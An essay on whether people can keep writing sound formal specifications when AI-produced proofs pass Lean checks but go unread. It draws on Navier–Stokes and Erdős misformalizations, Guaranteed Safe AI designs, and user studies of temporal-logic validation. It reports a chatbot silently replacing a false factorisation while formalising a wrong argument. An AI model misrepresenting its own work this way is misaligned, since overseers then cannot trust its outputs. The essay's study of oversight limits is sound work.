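# Whether people can keep writing good specifications when they never understand the solutions

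## What people must still get right when an answer is checked but not understood

A computer can verify that an answer meets a written requirement even when no person understands the answer. Some proposals for safe artificial intelligence would make this the normal way to use very capable machines. The machine produces a proof, a program or a design, a much simpler program checks it against a requirement that people wrote, and people then rely on it without having to understand how it works. This arrangement depends heavily on the requirement, so people must be able to write it and notice when it is wrong. It is an open question whether they would stay good at that after years of not understanding the answers.

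Mathematics supplied a large example in September 2026, when OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that about 10,000 AI agents, running on an unreleased model, had settled one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The problem asks whether smooth fluid motion in three dimensions can break down, with speeds growing without bound in a finite time. After about 88 hours, the agents arrived at a proof that it can. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check that each step follows from the ones before. The written proof runs to 166 pages and the Lean version to 616,000 lines. Soon afterwards, Gamburd (2026) observed in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* that, as far as anyone had said publicly, no human had read the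 written proof in full.

### The statement at the top of the file

When Lean accepts a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, it confirms only that the code proves the statement written at the top of the file. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* explained that somebody still has to check that this statement matches the real problem.

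For a fluid with velocity $v$, pressure $p$, constant density $\rho$ and viscosity $\nu$, under an outside force $f$, the equations are

$$\partial_t v + (v\cdot\nabla)v = -\tfrac{1}{\rho}\nabla p + \nu\,\Delta v + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot v = 0.$$

The left-hand equation is Newton's second law for a fluid, and the right-hand one means that the fluid cannot be compressed. Clay's official text lists four statements, any of which wins the prize if proved: two that smooth flows last forever and two that they can break down. OpenAI claims to have proved both breakdown statements, C and D. Statement C is roughly that there is a smooth starting velocity $v_0$ and a smooth force $f$ for which no smooth $v$ and $p$ solve the equations for all time while the kinetic energy stays bounded. Statement D is similar, but for a fluid whose motion is periodic in space.

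A *specification* is a statement of what a solution must do or satisfy, precise enough to check a solution against. Here it is statement C or D, written in Lean. The *checker* is the procedure, usually a program, that decides whether an output meets the specification. *Verification* means establishing that the output meets the written specification, and the computer does this. *Validation* means establishing that the written specification matches what people want, which cannot be done by running Lean. A *misformalization* is a formal statement that does not faithfully express the intended one, and a proof of it will pass the checker just as a proof of the right statement would. Checking the proof more strictly does not solve this problem. Rute (2025) pointed out that Comparator, a tool for checking a submitted proof against an official target, needs somebody to supply the target, which could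 itself be misformalized.

In March 2025, Joseph released Lean statements of the Clay problems in *Formalization of the Millennium Prize Problems* (2025) and asked for corrections, explaining that he was not a mathematician. Within two hours, Kim Morrison spotted that his Navier–Stokes statement fixed the starting conditions before posing the choice between smoothness and breakdown. A solver could have dealt with one convenient flow, but the real problem requires either a proof that every flow stays smooth or an example of one that breaks down. Mario Carneiro then noticed that the obvious repair, "either every flow stays smooth or some flow breaks down", is true by logic alone, so a prize-worthy proof has to establish one specific side.

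Ten months later the repaired statement was still wrong. In Freeman's thread *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes* (2026), on the Lean community's chat, Tomas Skrivan noticed that it required the lifetime of a solution, which the code defined as a real number, to equal infinity. No real number does, so "a smooth solution exists for all time" was false regardless of how fluids behave. The statement also let a solver choose the region of space on which the equations had to hold. Every equation holds trivially on an empty region, so any solution could be extended a little further in time, and "breakdown" was false too. Mirek Olšák used both faults to write a short Lean file, which he jokingly presented as a complete solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. The code's author had apparently taken the region's default value to be binding, although Morrison had warned in the earlier thread, about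 a different part of the same code, that anybody can override a default.

Skrivan then drafted a replacement statement for Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's public collection of open problems stated in Lean. Reviewers find some of the collection's errors, and companies find others by running their AI provers on it. Skrivan voiced doubts about details of his draft. The draft also failed to require that the starting velocity satisfy $\nabla\cdot v_0 = 0$, which none of the replies mentions. If a smooth, rapidly fading $v_0$ violates this condition, no solution can start from it, because the equations require $\nabla\cdot v = 0$ at every later moment and smoothness extends the condition back to time zero. The "breakdown" statement can then be proved in a few lines that have nothing to do with how fluids behave. Less than an hour and a half later, Skrivan submitted a different version. He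 had decided to write out Clay's four statements as the official text gives them, and that text includes the condition.

OpenAI's announcement does not say where its formal statement came from or who compared it with Clay's text. The history above shows that errors in formal statements are common, even for a famous problem with an official wording and willing expert readers, but it is not evidence that OpenAI's statement is wrong.

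Even a faithful translation may miss what people most wanted to know, because the official wording may not match it. Clay's breakdown statements allow an outside force to push the fluid, and OpenAI's construction uses one, which left the version with no force open. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that on 20 November Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, claimed to have settled that version. Their paper depends on a file of numerical data that they had not yet released. Clay responded to OpenAI's claim on 11 September, saying that the problem had "apparently been settled" and promising an unhurried review. Under its rules, Clay will consider a solution for the prize only after it has been in print for two years and mathematicians generally accept it. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

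### Reading the proof is a separate matter

*Understanding a solution* means being able to say why it works, which assumptions it uses, and when it would fail. People can still understand a solution that a machine helped produce. Buckmaster and Alpöge used AI and Lean for an earlier result on related equations, and Gamburd reports that Buckmaster explained its main ideas to the mathematician Terence Tao in a half-hour phone call. Nobody appears to have explained the main ideas of the 166 pages in this way.

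Even a patient reader of those pages may not understand the proof that the computer checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean code and found that the two differ. One lemma in the paper controls the first $m$ derivatives of a certain function using $m+4$ derivatives of the function it comes from. The closest theorem in the Lean code is weaker. It needs $m+5$ derivatives because its proof gets the bound by summing a different series.

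Bastounis and colleagues use a school-level example to show how a chatbot can turn a wrong argument into a valid formal proof. They gave it a bad proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \ge 0$ whenever $x \ge -1$, which relied on the false factorisation $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The chatbot used the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, without saying so, and returned a valid proof, although the original argument was still wrong. The researchers do not claim that OpenAI's paper contains an error, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two different proofs. For anyone who relies on the result, confidence comes from the short formal statement and the checker, and the readable paper adds less than one might expect.

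### Why safety proposals depend on specifications

*Check-based safety* means relying on an AI output because it passed a check, whether or not anyone understands it. This appeals to people who fear that a capable system might mislead its users. If the system does only technical work, such as proofs, software or circuit designs, a program can test its outputs, and being persuasive doesn't help a wrong proof pass.

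Technical domains also encourage people to check answers without understanding them, for a reason that has little to do with safety. Gamburd points out that a proof checker's verdicts are free and need no human judge, so developers can train on them at enormous scale, and that nothing in such training favours legible proofs over illegible ones. He expects that there will soon be proofs no human could follow in a lifetime. Developers could choose to reward clarity as well, but the incentives he describes would probably lead to unread output by default.

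Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues (2024) set out the best-known general design of this kind in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee therefore depends on the specification and the world model. If the specification omits a kind of harm, or the world model omits a way of causing it, the system may cause that harm even though the proof is valid. Dalrymple also directed Safeguarded AI, a programme at the British research funder ARIA that set out to develop tools for this approach.

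Navier–Stokes was an easy case by comparison. A theorem requires no model of the world, and Charles Fefferman of Princeton, a leading expert, had written the official problem description. There is no agreed statement of what it means for a plan for running the power grid to harm no one.

Most people will probably first meet this problem in software. Martin Kleppmann, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued in *Prediction: AI will make formal verification go mainstream* (2025) that AI will make it easy to prove programs correct, and that the hard part will then be defining the specification and knowing whether the proved properties are the ones people cared about. He noted that reading and writing formal specifications still takes expertise, but he saw the change as progress because writing a specification is much faster than writing a proof by hand.

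A recent case in physics comes close to the check-based reliance these designs imagine. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had proved the first part of another Clay problem, which concerns whether Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind three of the four fundamental forces, has firm foundations. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reported that five outside physicists convened by OpenAI judged that the Lean formalisation corresponded to the problem, but said they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page proof. Judging the formalisation was itself demanding. In Joseph's thread the year before, Alex Meiburg had guessed that merely stating the full problem in Lean would be enough work for a doctorate, and Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had passed on the view that it was too loosely defined to formalise at all. The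 five physicists learnt their subject when people still worked out its results for themselves, and it is unclear whether successors who had always relied on certificates could make the same judgement.

### The argument in four premises

*Specification expertise* is the ability to state a problem worth solving, to write its specification, and to notice when a specification is wrong. The worry about check-based safety is that it would use this expertise up:

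1. Where people rely on outputs because they passed a check, safety rests on the specification being right.
2. Writing and checking specifications takes expertise that people learn from solutions they understand.
3. Long reliance on outputs that nobody understands removes that source of learning.
4. Nothing else replaces it.

If all four hold, specifications get worse over time and fewer people notice. The checker would not reveal the decline, because it would pass outputs at the same rate as before.

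If a system has no other protection, its safety depends on the specification almost by definition. Real systems usually have other protections. A bridge part that meets a faulty specification may still crack in testing, and operators can watch a new system and switch it off. These protections make safety depend less on the specification, but they don't remove that dependence, and how much they catch is an empirical question.

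The other three premises are wholly empirical, and the Navier–Stokes episode is mixed evidence for them. One premise is that specification expertise comes from understanding earlier solutions. Some of the faults in the Lean statements could be found without knowing anything about fluids. Carneiro used elementary logic, and anyone fluent in Lean could have seen that a real number cannot equal infinity. But noticing the missing condition on the starting velocity required knowing what an incompressible flow is. Skrivan remarked in Freeman's thread that Navier–Stokes was the only Clay problem whose statement he felt reasonably able to check. So some of the expertise seems to be general and some specific to the subject. The premise is more plausible for the subject-specific part, though knowing a subject is not quite the same as having understood earlier solutions in it.

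The claim that reliance removes the source of learning covers two processes. People may lose a skill through disuse (*deskilling*), and newcomers may never acquire it because a machine did the work that would have taught them (*never-skilling*). Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) described a version of both for industrial plant operators. But neither follows merely because nobody had read an output on the day it passed its check. In November 2026, Alpöge also released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He admits that he does not yet fully understand the proof. The number theorist Frank Calegari responded, as Hindustan Times reported, "Now the work on RH can begin." Famous theorems will attract people who want to know why they are true. In the January thread, Jason Rute worried about the little theorems that get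 no such attention, and most of what a working AI system produces would be like these.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, made a related argument in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023). He argued that people who delegate the research needed to make AI safe are limited by their own understanding of the problem, since they have to ask for the right thing and recognise it when it arrives. This supports the idea that writing specifications requires expertise. But the argument concerns what people know when they delegate, and doesn't establish that delegating repeatedly would erode that knowledge. Kleppmann's point also covers the need for expertise but not where it comes from. Gamburd does fear a long-run loss of understanding, but as a loss to mathematics and to the Enlightenment ideal of knowledge that anyone can check for themselves. Specifications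 play little part in that concern.

The most demanding premise is that nothing else replaces the lost learning, since one adequate substitute would defeat it. Old solutions remain in textbooks, and a profession could set aside time to work through them. AI systems might explain their own proofs well enough to teach from, or take over writing and checking specifications altogether. The argument also holds only if the loss outpaces whatever remedy people try. Most of the available evidence on these questions comes from other skills, such as colonoscopy, accounting, flying and programming, so its relevance depends on how closely those skills resemble writing specifications.

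## How understanding a solution improves the next specification

The argument assumes that people learn to write specifications from solutions they understand. If so, understanding must teach them something they couldn't learn just as well from seeing a solution pass its checks or watching it in use. When a solution passes, the specification writer learns only that it met the requirements she wrote down. When she watches it in use, she learns what it does in the situations that happen to arise, including things she forgot to forbid. If she understands why it works, she can also tell which of her assumptions it depends on, what she left unconstrained, and which similar problems are worth posing next.

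### A steel rod that passes its check

Suppose an engineer asks a machine for the lightest solid round steel rod, 2 m long, that can carry 10 kN in compression, roughly the weight of a small car. She states one limit: the stress must not exceed 250 MPa, the yield stress at which this steel starts to deform permanently. Stress is load divided by cross-sectional area, so the lightest rod has

$$A = \frac{P}{\sigma} = \frac{10{,}000\ \text{N}}{250\ \text{MPa}} = 40\ \text{mm}^2, \qquad r = \sqrt{A/\pi} \approx 3.6\ \text{mm}.$$

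This rod is about as thick as a pencil and weighs 0.63 kg. It passes the check, but it is useless. A slender rod under compression bows sideways and collapses long before the steel yields. For a rod whose ends can turn but not move sideways ("pinned" ends), Euler's formula gives the load at which this happens:

$$P_{\text{cr}} = \frac{\pi^2 E I}{L^2}.$$

Here $E$ is the stiffness of the material, 200 GPa for steel, and $I = \pi r^4/4$ measures how well the cross-section resists bending. The rod buckles at about 63 N, the weight of a 6 kg bag. To raise the buckling load to 10 kN, the radius must be

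$$r = \left(\frac{4PL^2}{\pi^3 E}\right)^{1/4} \approx 12.7\ \text{mm},$$

which makes the rod about 12.6 times as heavy, at 7.9 kg. The stress in it is only 20 MPa, so the one limit in the original specification no longer affects the design at all.

Suppose the next job is the same, except that the machine may use a hollow tube. An engineer who saw only that the first rod passed would write the yield limit again. One who watched the rod bow would add something about bowing, but she might not know what. She might set a minimum wall thickness based on the solid rod, which would rule out good tubes. She might insist on stronger steel, which wouldn't help, because buckling depends on stiffness and all ordinary steels are about equally stiff. Or she might require the tube to stay straight under the load, which is a good requirement, although somebody still has to turn it into a calculation that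 a checker can run.

An engineer who knows why the rod buckled can write a better next specification. She knows that material far from the axis resists bending best, which is the reason to ask for a tube. She also knows that Euler's formula assumes the cross-section keeps its shape, which a solid rod does but a thin tube may not. If the specification included only the yield limit and Euler's formula, the machine could return a tube with a radius of 32 mm and a wall 0.2 mm thick, which weighs no more than the original rod. It could also return a tube of the same weight with a radius of 1 m and a wall thinner than kitchen foil, which would pass both checks and crumple at once. So she adds a limit on wrinkling of the wall. Somebody who had only copied Euler's formula into a list of checks would have no reason to add one. She might also ask whether the ends could be clamped rather than pinned,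 since this would halve the weight of a solid rod.

The example shows that understanding can improve the next specification, but not that the understanding has to come from each new solution. Any engineer could have learnt about buckling from a textbook without seeing the 3.6 mm rod. The argument is stronger when a machine's solutions work for reasons that no textbook yet explains.

### Why specifications might depend on solutions

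Several authors have argued that people cannot finish a specification before they know something about the solution. In *On the Inevitable Intertwining of Specification and Implementation* (1982), the computer scientists William Swartout and Robert Balzer disputed the doctrine that programmers should settle what a program must do before deciding how it will do it. They argued that technology may force a change in the specification. For example, a programmer who stores a stack of data in a fixed array has to limit its depth. They also argued that an implementation may suggest improvements. If a text editor's search command uses an existing pattern-matching routine that supports wildcards, its designers may decide to offer them to users.

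Their main example was a controller for a machine that sorts packages, which slide down chutes and through switches into bins. The obvious specification is that every package reaches its bin. But packages slide at different speeds and can bunch up, leaving no time to move a switch between them. The specification then has to cover what happens to a package that goes the wrong way, a question raised by thinking about how the chutes and switches work. An operator who had never studied the design would also see packages landing in the wrong bins, though, so the example only partly supports the argument.

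In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is a "theory" in the programmers' heads, which lets them explain how the program relates to the world, justify each part of it, and respond sensibly to requests for changes. Naur describes a group that wanted to extend another group's compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. They had the full code, extensive documentation and advice from the original group. Even so, in several important cases the extensions they proposed ignored facilities that the compiler's structure already offered, and would have damaged its design. The original group spotted the problems immediately and found simple solutions that fitted the existing structure.

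Naur's case is relevant because responding to a request for changes is close to writing the next specification. It also gives a reason to doubt that people could keep their skill by reading machine-made solutions. The second group could read everything but still lacked the theory that the first group had acquired by building the compiler. If Naur is right, explanations of finished solutions may be a poor substitute for producing them. But his evidence is a few cases from his own experience, and he did not test whether a longer or better explanation would have been enough.

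The philosopher Imre Lakatos gave a detailed account of how a proof can improve a statement. *Proofs and Refutations*, published as a book in 1976, follows an imaginary class discussing Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, $V - E + F = 2$, where $V$, $E$ and $F$ count corners, edges and faces. A cube has $8 - 12 + 6 = 2$, but a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0. One response is to list such solids as exceptions, which Lakatos called exception-barring. Another is to find the step of the proof that fails for the picture frame. The proof removes one face and stretches the rest flat, which is impossible for the frame because of its hole. The students can then restrict the theorem to solids that can be flattened this way, which Lakatos called lemma-incorporation. This condition also excludes other solids with holes that nobody has thought of yet.

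An appendix to the book applies the idea to a real episode. In 1821, Augustin-Louis Cauchy published a proof that if a series of continuous functions converges, its sum is continuous. Fourier's series for functions with jumps seemed to contradict it. Niels Henrik Abel responded in 1826 by confining himself to a safe class of series. In 1847, Philipp Ludwig von Seidel examined the proof closely and found the assumption it needed, which mathematicians now call uniform convergence. The counterexamples had been known for decades, but people needed to analyse the proof to learn how to state the theorem correctly. Historians still disagree about what Cauchy meant by convergence, so the episode may be less clear-cut than Lakatos presented it.

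Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber took this dependence furthest in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), a paper on social policy. They argued that some problems, which they called "wicked", have no definitive formulation, because what a planner needs to know depends on the solution she has in mind. A planner who thinks people are poor because they lack skills will describe poverty as a problem for schools, while one who blames the economy will describe a different problem. They contrasted wicked problems with "tame" ones, such as solving an equation, where the task is clear and people can tell when they have finished. The requirement that a plan for the power grid harm no one looks wicked. If it is, check-based safety has a more basic difficulty than a gradual loss of skill, because even an expert with full understanding could not write a final specification.

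### Do good solvers pose better problems?

Research on mathematics education offers some evidence on whether good problem solvers also pose better problems. Edward Silver and Jinfa Cai, in *An Analysis of Arithmetic Problem Posing by Middle School Students* (1996), gave 509 students a short story about friends who share the driving on a trip and asked them to write questions that could be answered from it. The students also tried to solve eight fairly complex problems. Those who did well wrote a larger number of mathematical questions, and more complex ones, than those who did not.

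This correlation does not show that solving problems taught the students to pose them. General ability, reading skill or better teaching may explain both skills, or posing problems may have made the students better at solving them. *The Effects of Problem Posing on Student Mathematical Learning* (Roslinda Rosli, Mary Margaret Capraro and Robert Capraro, 2014) pooled experiments in which teachers had students practise posing, and found gains in problem solving as well as in the problems they posed. Skill at solving is also not always enough to pose good problems. *Creativity and Mathematical Problem Posing* (Xianwei Van Harpen and Bharath Sriraman, 2013) found that even students in advanced high-school courses in the United States and China had trouble posing good or original geometry problems.

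Silver, Mamona-Downs and colleagues came closer to the causal question in *Posing Mathematical Problems* (1996). They asked 53 middle-school teachers and 28 trainee teachers to pose problems about a ball bouncing around a billiard table, before and after working on one such problem. They posed fewer problems the second time, but the focus of the problems shifted, partly in response to what they had met while solving. This modestly supports the idea that solving changes which questions people ask. However, everyone did the tasks in the same order, so tiredness or having used up their best ideas could explain the drop. The change of focus is also not necessarily an improvement.

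These studies are only indirectly relevant to expertise in writing specifications. A school problem is good if it is solvable and interesting, and nobody is harmed if it omits a condition. None of the studies compared people who understood a solution with people who knew only that it was correct. A direct test would be to give two groups the same machine-made solution, explain it to only one group, and have both write a specification for a related problem. An independent expert could then count the important conditions each group missed.

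### What happened with three Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed over a thousand problems, often in a sentence or two. Thomas Bloom collects them on a website, and many also have Lean statements in Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures, the collection that received the repaired Navier–Stokes statement. According to a paper about the collection, *Formal Conjectures* (2026), OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used the collection's statement, changing only imports, notation and similar details. Three Erdős problems show how attempts at a solution have changed the statements.

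**Problem 124** concerns whole numbers $d_1 < d_2 < \dots < d_r$, all at least 3, for which

$$\frac{1}{d_1-1} + \dots + \frac{1}{d_r-1} \ge 1.$$

The numbers 3, 4 and 7 are an example, since $\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac16=1$. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of distinct powers of the $d_i$. In 2025, the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave the Lean statement to Aristotle, a prover built by Harmonic, and Aristotle proved it.

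Two things were wrong with the statement. Terence Tao wrote that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis in two of the three papers where he posed the problem. *Formal Conjectures* mentions an unintended extra hypothesis in the Lean statement, which Aristotle's proof did not use. The problem's current entry in the collection, Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, shows that these faults are separate. It now contains two questions. The one Alexeev settled comes from a 1997 paper by Erdős and allows the power $d^0 = 1$ for every $d$. The other, from a 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li, allows only powers from $d^k$ upwards, for some $k \ge 1$, and requires that the $d_i$ have no common factor. Erdős had therefore left out the restriction that makes the problem hard.

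The proof of the easier version shows why the restriction matters. By a known result called Brown's criterion, a list of whole numbers in increasing order, starting with 1, can make every positive whole number as a sum of distinct entries if each entry is at most 1 more than the sum of those before it. Let $x$ be any power on the list. For each $d$, the powers of $d$ smaller than $x$ add up to at least $(x-1)/(d-1)$. Adding these up over all the $d_i$ gives at least

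$$(x-1)\left(\frac{1}{d_1-1} + \dots + \frac{1}{d_r-1}\right) \ge x-1,$$

so the criterion holds. Without the 1s, it fails at the first step. And if all the $d_i$ were multiples of 3, say, every sum would be a multiple of 3 too, so the harder version needs the condition about common factors. Somebody who had seen only the pass would know that the statement was true. Somebody who followed these few lines would also know which assumption made it easy and how to pose a harder question.

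**Problem 728** asks about whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $n$ for which $a!\,b!$ divides $n!\,(a+b-n)!$, where $n!$ means $1\times2\times\dots\times n$. As originally stated, $a$ and $b$ had to be larger than $\varepsilon n$ for some small $\varepsilon$, and the question was whether the gap $a+b-n$ could exceed $C \log n$. The team behind AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, noticed that enormous values of $b$ satisfy this trivially. One can take any large enough $w$ and set

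$$a = n+w+1, \qquad b = \frac{(n+w+1)!}{n!} - 1.$$

Then $a!\,b!$ equals $n!\,(b+1)!$, which clearly divides $n!\,(b+1+w)!$, as required.

Requiring $a$ and $b$ to be at most $n$ would still allow trivial solutions. For example, $a = b = n$ works because both sides equal $n!\,n!$, and $b = n-1$ works when $a$ is a large divisor of $n$. Erdős and his co-authors presumably wanted $a$ and $b$ to stay below $(1-\varepsilon)n$. The repaired Lean statement in Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728* instead adds the requirement that the gap be less than $C' \log n$, for any chosen $C' > C$. This excludes the trivial solutions for large $n$, where their gaps are far bigger than $\log n$.

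This vagueness affected the solution too. Sothanaphan (2026) recounts in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* that Kevin Barreto announced on 4 January 2026 that GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle had produced a proof. Participants in the problem's online forum agreed that it settled only one reading of the question and counted it as a partial result. The next day, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be adapted to the version they now thought Erdős had intended. On 6 January, Aristotle produced a Lean proof of that version.

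Sothanaphan then worked with ChatGPT to turn a simplified Lean proof into ordinary mathematics. The proof sets $n = 2m$, $b = m$ and $a = m+k$, which reduces the problem to showing that $\binom{m+k}{k}$ divides $\binom{2m}{m}$. For a prime $p$, the exponent of the highest power of $p$ that divides $\binom{2m}{m}$ equals the number of carries when adding $m$ to itself in base $p$. A counting argument then shows that some $m$ produces many carries for every small prime, while none of $m+1, \dots, m+k$ is divisible by an unusually high power of such a prime.

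Once the proof was readable, people could see what else it could prove. Tao observed that its main constraint was a single counting step, which still works for gaps as large as $\exp(c\sqrt{\log n})$ for a small constant $c$, far larger than $\log n$. Sothanaphan extracted from the argument a general theorem that also settles Erdős problems 729 and 401. This is strong evidence that understanding helps people see which nearby results they can prove. But AI systems solved 729 and 401, on 10 and 11 January, before people noticed that the same argument covered them. ChatGPT also drafted much of Sothanaphan's explanation, so people may not have to reach this kind of understanding without help.

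Problem 978 shows how a condition can go wrong when people copy it without the reason for it. Let $f$ be a polynomial of degree $k$ with integer coefficients that does not factor into simpler polynomials. A number is $j$-power-free if no $j$th power greater than 1 divides it. Erdős proved in 1953 that $f(n)$ is $(k-1)$-power-free for infinitely many $n$, except possibly when $k$ is a power of two. The open question is whether $f(n)$ is also $(k-2)$-power-free for infinitely many $n$.

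On 1 March 2026, the Lean version of this question in Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 978* covered every degree $k$ above 2. It was false for $k = 3$, because a number is 1-power-free only if no prime divides it, so $f(n)$ would have to equal 1 or −1 infinitely often, which no cubic does. By 25 May, the Lean version required that $k > 3$ and that $k$ not be a power of two. It also required a positive leading coefficient, a convention that *Arithmetical Properties of Polynomials* (Erdős, 1953) states at the start for all its polynomials. That condition makes no difference here, because $f(n)$ and $-f(n)$ have the same divisors.

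The May version was still false. Consider

$$f(x) = (x-2)(x-1)x(x+1)(x+2) + 8 = x^5 - 5x^3 + 4x + 8.$$

This polynomial does not factor, and it meets every condition in the May version. But the product of five consecutive whole numbers is always a multiple of 8, so $f(n)$ is too. Since $8 = 2^3$, $f(n)$ is never 3-power-free, which contradicts the statement that it is 3-power-free for infinitely many $n$.

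The reason for Erdős's exception explains what went wrong. The product of $k$ consecutive whole numbers is a multiple of $k!$, and the number of factors of 2 in $k!$ is $k$ minus the number of 1s in $k$ written in binary. A power of two has a single 1, so $2^{k-1}$ may divide every value of $f$, which is why Erdős made an exception. In the harder question, the problem arises if $2^{k-2}$ divides every value, which can also happen when $k$ has two 1s in binary, as 5, 6, 9 and 10 do. The May version included a condition against such fixed divisors, but it used the exponent $k-1$ from the easier question.

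The wording in *Formal Conjectures* has the right exponent. It requires that for every prime $p$ there is some $n$ for which $p^{k-2}$ does not divide $f(n)$. But it still excludes powers of two, which is no longer necessary. This exclusion rules out $n^4 + 2$, the example the problem mentions, so the collection has to state that case separately.

### Could software have found these faults?

One might object that many of these repairs didn't require anyone to understand a solution. Aristotle's proof of problem 124 never used the extra hypothesis, and anyone could have found this out by deleting it and rerunning the checker. A prover can produce strange outputs, such as the trivial solutions to 728, by itself. It could also have disproved both faulty versions of 978. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) built programs that look for such faults in Lean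 statements, including counterexamples, hypotheses that nothing can satisfy, and variables the formula never uses.

This objection is largely right about detection. But there are usually several ways to repair a specification after a strange output, and choosing the right one takes more knowledge. After seeing that $a = b = n$ solves 728, one could require $a$ and $b$ to be different, keep both well below $n$, or limit the gap. The first would still allow the solutions with $b = n-1$, but the other two are reasonable. Ammanamanchi and colleagues accept that programs like theirs cannot determine whether a statement captures what its author meant. They also tried language models, which can reason about meaning, but they think people still need to verify the results.

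Choosing a repair did not always require understanding a solution, however. The forum participants picked the intended version of problem 728 before a proof of it existed, by asking what Erdős must have wanted. For problem 124, comparing his papers would have been enough to show that a restriction was missing. This counts against a strong form of the premise, that every improvement to a specification comes from understanding the last solution. People can also learn from the literature, from familiarity with a subject, and from knowing why somebody asked the question.

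Understanding helped most where a single counterexample would have led to a poor repair. If a prover had returned the degree-5 polynomial for problem 978, someone could have excluded degree 5 and waited for the next failure, at degree 6. Lakatos called this kind of repair exception-barring. It would never end here, because infinitely many degrees have two 1s in binary. Knowing where the fixed divisors come from leads to one condition that covers all these cases.

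That explanation was available long before 2026, but the people who wrote the May version still copied the wrong exponent. So keeping explanations of old solutions in a library may not be enough. The people who write specifications also have to know those explanations well enough to notice when a condition no longer serves its purpose.

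## How well people write and check specifications today

If years of relying on unread answers would weaken people's ability to write specifications, the danger depends partly on how well they write them now. Researchers have mostly measured this with small logic exercises, in which participants either translate between English and a formal language or judge whether a formal rule achieves a stated purpose. People do badly at the second task, which is a small-scale version of validating a specification.

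### Would this rule always win the game?

In *STL* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann asked 62 adults to check rules for robots playing capture the flag on a grid. The blue side wins by reaching a flag and bringing it home while avoiding any red robots, which never move. Each participant saw a starting position and a rule, and had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win. The rules were in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must be true of a system and when.

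Suppose there is one blue robot, it starts at home, and the rule is

$$F_{[0,15]}(\text{at flag}) \;\land\; F_{[0,30]}(\text{at home}) \;\land\; G_{[0,30]}(\text{clear of red}).$$

$F_{[0,15]}$ means "at some step from 0 to 15" and $G_{[0,30]}$ means "at every step from 0 to 30". In words, the robot must reach the flag by step 15, be at home at some point in the first 30 steps, and stay clear of red throughout. This sounds like a description of winning, but the robot is already at home at step 0, so it can walk to the flag and stay there. To rule this out, the author has to put the return inside the first condition:

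$$F_{[0,15]}\big(\text{at flag} \land F_{[0,15]}(\text{at home})\big).$$

Now the robot must be home within 15 steps after it reaches the flag. The rules in the experiment were about this size or larger, with 17 to 49 symbols.

Each participant judged 30 cases picked at random from a set of 60. They could answer that the rule was valid, that it was invalid because no plan could obey it, or that it was invalid because some plan that obeyed it would lose. On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random would have scored 33%, but half of the rules were valid, so approving every rule without reading it would have scored about 50%.

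Participants were usually right about valid rules but usually wrong about rules that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues found a similar bias towards approval when they reanalysed data from an earlier study of a related logic. They suggest that people may look for one winning plan and stop when they find it. For check-based safety, wrongly approving a specification is worse than wrongly rejecting one, because it lets a harmful output through rather than wasting time.

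The researchers showed some rules as formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but the format made no detectable difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole explanation.

Familiarity with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying systems, was weakly correlated with higher scores (rank correlation 0.279, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The 13 participants who rated themselves as familiar were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. If this is true of experts more generally, they might not notice if their skills declined.

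The experiment doesn't show how well a professional team would do. Most participants came from the general public, everyone was new to the game, and a correct answer earned them only 67 cents. Formal-methods experts also rarely check rules by hand. Still, the participants had to consider everything a rule would permit, as would anyone validating a specification for an AI system.

### Extra effort made little difference

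In a follow-up study, also called *STL* (2024), Hurley, Paleja and colleagues simplified the game and tried to make people think harder about it. The robot only had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming next to a red player, and participants only had to answer "valid" or "invalid". Some of the 55 participants simply answered. Others first had to draw paths that obeyed the rule, either three winning paths to approve it or one losing path to reject it. For some of these participants, software confirmed that each path obeyed the rule.

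Overall accuracy was 65%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Participants who drew paths spent 36 to 40 minutes on the task, while those who didn't spent 20. Those who drew paths scored 66% without the software and 67% with it, and those who only answered scored 62%. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The researchers note that this way of teaching has mostly shown benefits over a semester or more, so a single session may have been too short.

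The paths help explain why the extra work made so little difference. When a rule was invalid, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with paths that obeyed it. People may have understood the rule well enough to find three ways of winning, then stopped looking for a way to lose. One participant described a better method, which was to imagine the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught.

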